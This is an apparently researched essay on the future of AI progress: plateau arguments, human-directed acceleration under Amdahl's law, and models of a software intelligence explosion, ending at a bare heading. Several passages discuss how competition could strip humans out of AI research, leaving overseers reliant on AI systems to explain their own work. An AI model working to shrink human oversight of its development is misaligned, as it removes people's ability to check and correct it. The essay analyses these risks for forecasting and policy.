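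Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, capability rises to 100 as efficiency reaches 10, then stays there however much efficiency improves. Real systems are surely less rigid, but the LessWrong reply assumes that the problem doesn't exist.

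### Running out of data

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that natural text for training models will run out around 2029, about when companies can no longer sustain the present growth in spending without a transformative commercial success. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly than now. Progress comparable to that of the first six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

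Repeating old data helps less than you would expect from the quantity. The discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* gives the example of 10,000 descriptions of different churches. A model learning to work out a building's purpose from them practises the same exercise 10,000 times, even though the descriptions look varied.

Data may nonetheless be the easiest of these shortages to relieve. Genewein and colleagues think models could train on data from their own activity in simulations and in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues expect only a one-time gain from better filtering of old text, but think AI systems could help design new reinforcement learning environments. The essay counters that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. If so, new environments would make models more reliable but not much more capable, and running out of text would matter a great deal.

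### Doubts about language models

LeCun's objection would apply even with unlimited chips. Before leaving Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports. He favours "world models", which would learn from data about the physical world instead of just language. Other sceptics blame how models are trained more than how they are built. Today's models need vastly more practice than people do to learn a new skill; a learner driver in Florida, for example, must log only 50 supervised hours. Needing so much practice would be a serious handicap in research, where a truly new problem comes with few examples or none.

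Marcus distrusts the evidence for scaling itself. Scaling laws describe how models have improved with more data and compute. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he calls them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law". A pattern that nobody can derive from deeper principles could stop without warning, and he thinks this one has already begun to fade.

He also thinks language models are unreliable imitators. Unreliability matters more in research than in conversation because research projects have many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches its mistakes, completes a 100-step project without error only 37% of the time.

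If these critics are right about the method, AI agents might keep optimising language models but fail to invent the successor needed to get past the ceiling, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Anthropic accepts that progress might need a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models. It observes that ideas that important arrive years apart.

A plateau of this kind would end when someone found the new idea, and several prominent researchers have left frontier companies to look for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicts a different kind of progress more than a stall. He describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and the present as a return to "the age of research again, just with big computers".

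LeCun's claim also depends heavily on the word "just". Companies no longer just scale up text prediction. They also add reinforcement learning, tools and long stretches of reasoning, so progress could continue even if he is right about pure scaling. Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that even scaling will stop working soon, which leaves the sceptics relying on "a hunch".

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

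Worries that AI progress might hit a wall grew in the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 beat its predecessor by only small margins on benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November, according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said a wall was "a clear possibility" and might cause a financial crash, though he thought continued progress was more likely.

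Progress continued. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper limit of what its tasks can measure. Tests that once looked demanding have also stopped being useful. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Anthropic calls a plateau unlikely because every capability it can measure, including vaguer ones such as code quality, has followed the same curve, and it has not yet seen that curve bend. As the S-curve table shows, this is good evidence that progress has not hit a ceiling today, but it is only weak evidence about 2028.

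Results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with the view that language models only imitate. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the achievements of 2026. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His newsletter is a second-hand source for such a large claim, but if the proof holds, it is very strong evidence that the method had not reached its limits by late 2026. He also mentions a steep fall in the stock market that month, and money to extend AI capabilities could become harder to find even while they rise.

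These results most weaken the claim that progress had already stalled, but they don't refute every sceptical claim. Ord notes that reinforcement learning works on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so benchmarks now overstate how good models are at everything else. Mathematics is the clearest example of a checkable task. Research judgement remains Claude's weak point. Marcus's complaint about profits and the arithmetic behind Halperin's argument also still stand.

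### A world with frozen capabilities

Even if models never improved again, a great deal would change. Anthropic's example is Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and repairing them became the bottleneck. Anthropic also expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. Most firms have barely started, and if nine in ten executives have seen no effect on productivity or employment, most of the gains from today's systems are still to come. Anthropic thinks a plateau would give governments and societies more time to adapt than either of the other two futures it describes.

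Existing abilities would also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", meaning that the intellectual work AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity. One of their examples is translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Cheap access to old models would help less in contests such as cyber-defence, where an opponent may have a better model.

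How far costs fell would depend on what caused the plateau. If investors withdrew but researchers kept finding efficiencies, the fourfold decline might continue. If algorithms also stopped improving, only better hardware would make the job cheaper. With costs falling 1.5-fold a year, the $1 billion job would still cost about $17 million after ten years.

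## The case for continued acceleration under human direction

Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards continued acceleration under human direction. The case for this starts with the fact that ideas as important as the Transformer are rare, and most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is now very good at that kind of work.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of research work. So even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who concentrate on setting direction can each steer far more research than before.

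Anthropic sells the product it is praising here, and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, found "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in its account, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. But METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. METR also found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. So the models still need people, but this has not yet stopped progress from speeding up.

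### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes as a share of the time it used to take. If AI does 90% of the work in a 100-day project 50 times faster, its part shrinks from 90 days to 1.8. The human part still takes 10 days, so the project takes 11.8 days and is about 8.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 times.

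| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 500 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 19 | 20 |
| 1% | 34 | 83 | 100 |

If people still do 10% of the work, making the AI ten times faster barely speeds up the research. Cutting the human share to 1% roughly quadruples the speed-up, even if the AI gets no faster. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to automate the work people still do.

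The formula simplifies research by treating it as a fixed job whose steps happen one after another. In practice, a researcher can judge one experiment while AI runs the next, and AI can help with the judging too. Both would raise the ceiling. But faster AI also produces more code and results for people to check, so the human part of the job may grow.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point about the last 5% of a process, which might be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. AI could get around these obstacles by inventing new ways of working. Indian drug makers did this in the 1990s when they found much cheaper manufacturing processes, but it took them years of trial and negotiation with regulators.

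Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which would require AI to take over most of the work of setting direction or make people far quicker at it. Each person's output would have to grow 100-fold or 1,000-fold. But if setting direction takes 5% of the work and gets no faster, output per person can grow at most 20-fold. A 100-fold gain requires the human share to fall to 1%, and a 1,000-fold gain requires 0.1%.

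### Too much code and too many ideas

Anthropic has already hit one of these limits. The company says human code review has become a new bottleneck. Its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would now need 40, a full working week.

Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. A test on past changes showed that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, because excellent engineers had missed those bugs. But the tool would have missed the other two thirds, so it can't yet replace human reviewers.

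Google seems to be in a similar position. AI writes more than 75% of its production code, but only 11.9% of proposed changes involved little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). Checking is expensive even when software does much of it. Huxiu also describes a study of self-improving AI systems in which verification accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost.

The other bottleneck at Anthropic is deciding which ideas deserve time and computing power. Staff who work with very capable models come up with many more projects, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so having still more ideas wouldn't help much. Anthropic suspects that spotting and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

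One person can also supervise only so many AI agents. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert imagines a researcher who gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to running three or four agents. Some people could get more out of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. The agents also resemble each other, so a large group tends to try the same few solutions. Lambert thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

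### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's account of its own laboratory, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is the most detailed description so far of how people and AI divide the work. In it, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

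The intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the six months that OpenAI studied, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure counts one-line corrections and rescues alike, and it leaves out the tasks that failed. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the multi-day tasks in its definition presumably need at least as much.

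By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend three days on something that a person would have done in one, or wouldn't have bothered to do.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code. By August, agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments. Attendance had fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take only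 a sentence. Even so, it fits reports from researchers there that people make the decisions and agents carry them out.

Progress has been uneven even among the tasks agents do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that by October, agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the 100-day project, people's work grows from 10% of the total time to about 85%, although they do no more of it than before.

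### Gradual change and large, steered change

People outside the laboratories also expect humans to stay in charge, but they disagree about how much will change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but they expect change to take decades. They call their view "AI as normal technology". Narayanan applied it to automated AI research in a 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

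He accepts that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, perhaps soon, but thinks the phrase covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model suggests changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an old technique for tuning a model's settings). At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects early self-improvement to help most with things a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

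Even then, Narayanan argues, the economy would change slowly. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. It took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electricity, which also required new ways of training and employing workers. He thinks the equivalent reorganisation for AI has hardly begun.

He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the engineer understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI speeds up the building, but that was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If nothing else got faster, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. That seems too low for AI research, given the near-doubling of speed that METR measured at Anthropic, though the low end of METR's margin of error is 1.5. AI laboratories may have more work that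 is easy to automate than most software companies.

Lambert also expects gradual change, but inside the laboratories as well as in the economy. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction reduces the gain from each cycle. Agents are good at improving one metric at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He predicts a few years of rapid gains that in hindsight will look more linear than exponential. This claim is bolder than Narayanan's, and the acceleration that METR measured is evidence against it, at least so far.

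Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped to draft the White House's AI Action Plan, thinks much larger changes are possible. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) argued that the automation of AI research was already under way and that the debate should be about how it happens. Ball was at a think tank when he wrote it but has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI (Foundation for American Innovation, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026), so he is no longer an outside observer.

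Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom about 800 look for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 explore new ones. Their work makes algorithms four times as efficient each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, having ten times as many, counting the automated ones, would raise the yearly gain to fortyfold. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the worthwhile gains. Automation might then only double the yearly gain to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold. The 200 researchers exploring new approaches could test far more of their unusual ideas, with AI systems working through countless variations on each.

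Ball doesn't say which of these will happen, and he leaves open the possibility that AI will change in ways that people can explain only afterwards. But he gives a good reason why people would keep directing the research. As long as chips are scarce, somebody has to decide which research gets them. In a large company, that involves arguments, strategy and office politics, which he thinks will be much harder to automate than coding.

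AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* also predicts a large change steered by people. It expects researchers to connect many specialised tools, each better than people at some piece of the work, into automated workflows, rather than a single machine rewriting itself. It nonetheless considers the comprehensive automation of research tasks inevitable, which raises the question of what the researchers will do once it is complete.

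### A stage or an endpoint

Amdahl's law makes human-directed acceleration hard to sustain. If people keep 10% of the work and get no faster at it, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. Progress could continue at that pace, but better AI would no longer speed it up. For the acceleration to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking. A project that once took 1,000 hours would need 100 hours of human work at a 10% share, 10 hours at 1% and one hour at 0.1%. With only one hour, a person could still be in charge but would have barely enough time to choose a goal and read a summary of the results.

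Competition also pushes laboratories to reduce the human share of the work. Imagine two laboratories with equally good models. One keeps people in 10% of the work, which limits its speed-up to a factor of 10. The other lets AI approve routine changes, which halves the human share and raises the limit to 20. The first laboratory must then do the same or risk falling behind. People could stop running AI research without either laboratory deciding that they should, because each keeps removing whichever human step slows it down most.

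Some people inside the laboratories expect full automation. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, had said a month earlier that he believed AI research would become automated from end to end. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) called this a reluctant view because he was not sure that society was ready. His two positions are compatible if human-directed acceleration comes next and full automation comes later. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute likewise found that people still set priorities and judged results, but considered it possible in principle for AI to do all the work of developing its successor.

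There are small signs of this at OpenAI. Researchers who worked on the first training phase of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. Staff responsible for post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. The recollections of a few employees are weak evidence of a trend, but one researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, according to Infobae.

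The usual reply is that a human has to check the work, which is true today because Claude's reviewer misses most of the bugs that cause incidents. Whether companies would keep human review under competition depends on how much mistakes cost them. Suppose that skipping it finishes a $500 million training run a month sooner but adds five percentage points to the chance of ruining the run. The added expected loss is $25 million, which a company might gladly pay for a month's lead. Checking is worth much more when a mistake could stay hidden, such as a flaw in a model's behaviour that passes to the successors it helps to build. Even then, the argument supports human review only while humans catch mistakes that AI reviewers miss.

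Responsibility is a stronger reason, because it doesn't depend on people being better at the work. Courts, customers and shareholders want a person to answer for what a company releases. Lambert thinks companies are very unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power as they like, however good the systems become. Technologik adds that people too often dismiss legal and commercial obstacles by vaguely citing "competitive pressures", even though laboratories need paying customers to fund their research.

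Most of these obstacles, however, apply to models used outside the laboratory. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research without persuading a customer or a regulator, and that internal use drives the feedback loop. Managers can also approve work without understanding it. People will probably keep control of budgets and goals for a long time because someone has to be responsible for them. That need gives much less protection to the people who choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI replaces them, managers will have to rely on AI systems to explain what the research they fund is producing.

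Narayanan recognises this danger. He thinks automating peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers, would be a trap because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. He wants people to spend more of their effort on evaluation as AI does more of the building. But he doesn't expect people to stay in charge by default, and he says preventing companies from handing control to AI will take policy and politics.

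## The case for runaway improvement

If companies do hand AI research over to AI systems, some researchers expect progress to get faster and faster from then on, even if nobody installs another chip. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will reach expert level at every part of AI research.
2. Companies will be able to run very large numbers of these systems.
3. The extra research will produce improvements faster than new improvements become harder to find.
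4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or the months it takes to train a model, will hold the process back for long.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. They call the outcome a software intelligence explosion because better software alone would drive it.

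In September 2026 the argument gained more prominent backers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the second paper isn't an independent check on the first.

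### From expert-level AI to millions of researchers

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. This research happens mostly on computers, and many of its results come with a score. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate it, and they know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If time horizons keep doubling about every three months, AI systems will complete tasks that take people several months by mid-2028. Even if they double only every four months, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in early 2026 would grow to about 1,500 hours, or nine months of work, by mid-2028.

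AI that can complete long tasks can't necessarily do a researcher's whole job. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, but only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. The first premise also has to cover "every part" of the research, because under Amdahl's law even a small share of the work left to humans limits the speed-up.

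The second premise is easier to defend. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar estimate by considering the chips that companies use to run models. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ.

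This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher will cost no more to run than today's models, but the first ones might cost far more. Eth and Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. This high initial cost would probably delay the larger workforce without preventing it, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a system that was a thousand times too expensive would reach the assumed cost in one to three years.

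*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which suggests that more copies cannot always make up for a lack of ability. The paper's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of work.

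The objection is a good reason not to treat a million copies of a mediocre system as a million experts, but it doesn't refute the rest of the argument. Chan and colleagues point out that if quantity can't replace quality, each gain in quality is worth more than the standard models assume. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that in some of these models AI researchers become cheaper to run but never smarter. He says these models describe an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He treats their results as something of a lower bound, because a real laboratory could try to make its AI researchers both cheaper and smarter.

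### Estimating the returns to research

The third premise holds if r, the returns to research, is above 1. People do the research today, so Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of human researchers grows.

Eth and Davidson's roughest example covers algorithms of all kinds. On problems with large datasets, the typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year. Over several decades, the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", and rightly, since few programmers spend their time inventing algorithms.

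Epoch AI made more careful estimates for several fields, fitting a model of research to data on efficiency and the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving large logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

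Only chess falls below the threshold. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, but its estimate is very uncertain, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also mention preliminary internal work at Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for large language models.

They then adjust these figures. Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps), and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double it again. These adjustments give a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from faster chips.

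The final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and any one of them is large enough to move r across 1.

The inputs to these estimates have problems too. The estimates mostly concern the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running one. It is also hard to count the human researchers behind past progress. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. But if that count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and total effort actually doubles every nine months, r is only 0.75.

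Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who counted the people publishing papers in three subfields of AI. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so a value below 1 is quite possible in two of the subfields. The evidence slightly favours the third premise, but most of it comes from related methods and an overlapping group of people.

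Software could still improve greatly within a year if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson think that software efficiency doubles about every six months today and that an automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times more efficient in ten months, before progress becomes very slow. They consider this very roughly comparable to a year of improvement in leading systems today, including gains from extra chips. If r is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

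### How progress could become ten times faster

The best-known numbers in the 22-author paper come from a short calculation that assumes r stays at the estimated level. Under that assumption, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

The calculation uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the two exponents in Jones's equation, 1.40 for research effort (λ) and 1.01 for the growing difficulty of new ideas (β). Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current pace of software progress according to one recent estimate. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start.

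For most of that time, little would seem unusual. Efficiency doubles about 3.7 times in the first year, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace, and more than five of the nine doublings come in the last five months. A runaway would therefore be hard to tell from ordinary good progress during most of the time left to respond.

The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation begin only when AI has taken over all of the research. The calculation assumes that r stays constant, although they say it must eventually fall, and it leaves out any shortage of compute or data. It shows how quickly progress would speed up if these premises were true, but it doesn't test them.

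The λ of 1.40 is also a problem, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model normally caps λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, but if β is instead kept at 1.01, progress would never speed up. An explosion is much less convincing if it depends on researchers becoming more productive as their number grows.

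In another respect, the calculation is conservative, because it assumes that adding millions of AI researchers does not immediately speed up progress from today's pace. If their arrival cut the first doubling to one month, all nine doublings would take less than four months.

The model may also be inaccurate at these speeds. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such equations on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, not on anything that doubles in weeks. They add that estimates of r may be too high, because some algorithms help only with very large amounts of compute, or too low, because the estimates mostly leave out what companies gain from better post-training and tools.

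### The months it takes to train a model

The need for compute to run experiments is probably the most serious of the possible obstacles in the fourth premise, and the evidence on it is mixed. Data may be less of a problem than in other fields, since the results of AI research are quick to check.

Training time is a more obvious difficulty. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and the next model can't help with research until the run ends.

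Eth and Davidson answer that some improvements, such as fine-tuning a model, changing its instructions or building better tools around it, need no long training run. Companies can also shorten the runs. Suppose researchers make training 30 times more efficient. They could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner. If the first run took two months and every generation repeated this gain, later runs would take about 20 days, then a week, then two days, and all the runs together would take no more than three months, however many there were.

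That reply shows that long training runs needn't stop an acceleration, but it requires a large gain in each generation. With only a threefold gain, researchers could have a faster run or a larger model, but not much of both. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

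Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. In the simplest models, capabilities head towards infinity at a fixed date, but this can happen only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI doubles the efficiency of the last and takes at least a month to build, efficiency can double at most 12 times a year. That is about 4.5 times the current pace, which is very fast but not a runaway without limit. Larger gains per generation would raise the pace, but they could not produce infinite growth by a fixed date if the generation time stayed the same.

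Ord also shows that progress can keep accelerating without capabilities ever becoming infinite. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, any number of them fit into 24 months. If they instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first, each is still shorter than the last, but their total length grows without limit, so capabilities remain finite at every date.

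This distinction matters more mathematically than in practice. In the second series, about 80 doublings still fit into five years, far more than any real technology is likely to achieve. Ord's result undermines the claim that growth above the threshold must lead to a singularity, but large and very rapid changes could still happen without one.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, of which the software loop is the fastest. In this loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps make more chips, for example by controlling robots that build and run the factories.

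A company can use better software almost immediately. A better chip design has to wait until a factory can manufacture it, and expanding chip production takes years because it requires new factories and power supplies. Forethought describes three types of explosion, which differ in how many of these feedback loops they involve. Software alone could drive the first. The second adds chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, also adds chip production.

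Chip research may have higher returns than software research. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they say both may be somewhat too high. The comparison also favours chips unfairly, because the hardware figures measure research by spending on both equipment and people, while the software estimates count only people. A high r means that each doubling will be quicker than the last, but the first may be slow, so chip design could easily pass the threshold and still take years to matter.

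The slower loops could still restart the faster one. If software progress stalled for lack of chips to run experiments on, new chips would let it resume, and the resulting better AI could improve the next chips. The model of linked research sectors by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues depends on connections like this.

Chan and colleagues use that work to answer the objection that some research tasks will be hard to automate. Such tasks limit the speed-up at any moment, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of them. If automation in both software and hardware advances quickly enough, growth can become explosive even though some tasks stay hard to automate throughout. This answer works in principle, but Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress.

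### How far a software explosion might go

Even if the four premises are true, the explosion could be small. Progress might accelerate for two or three doublings and then stop because no improvements are left. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate its size. Their model has four main inputs: how much full automation speeds up software progress at first, the value of r, how far software is from its limits, and how much productivity is lost when more researchers work in parallel. They assign a range of values to each and run the model many times.

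Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. They define a year of progress as the total made in a year at recent rates, including the part that comes from extra chips, so software alone would have to match that total. If companies kept adding chips, the gains would be larger.

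These claims are more modest than the word "explosion" suggests. Three years of progress in one year is an average speed-up of three, not much above the 1.9 that METR measured at Anthropic with people still in charge. But this speed-up would begin when AI systems could already do everything that AI researchers do.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate a very large intelligence explosion with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a millionfold gain in software could achieve. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as good as the top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each of these later systems would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

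They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits is the weakest input. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain, and had others review their guesses. Davidson later accepted a critic's point that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The wider uncertainty should also make readers less confident in the 60% and 20% figures.

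AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts the speed of takeoff by dividing the path into four milestones. A superhuman coder can do the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the intellectual work in AI research, including deciding what to study. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at this work than any person, and an artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best people at every intellectual task.

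The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divide that time by the speed-up that AI would provide along the way. Their central estimates of the speed-up are 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step would take less than five months. In the scenario, all four milestones arrive within a year.

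This method avoids estimating r, but it requires two other numbers that are at least as hard to find: how long people would take to build a superintelligent AI researcher on their own, and how much faster research goes with one. Nobody has observed either. The milestones are more useful than the dates because they show that the hardest step for the argument may come early, between a system that writes all the code and one that can decide what the code should be for.

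### Where a runaway ends

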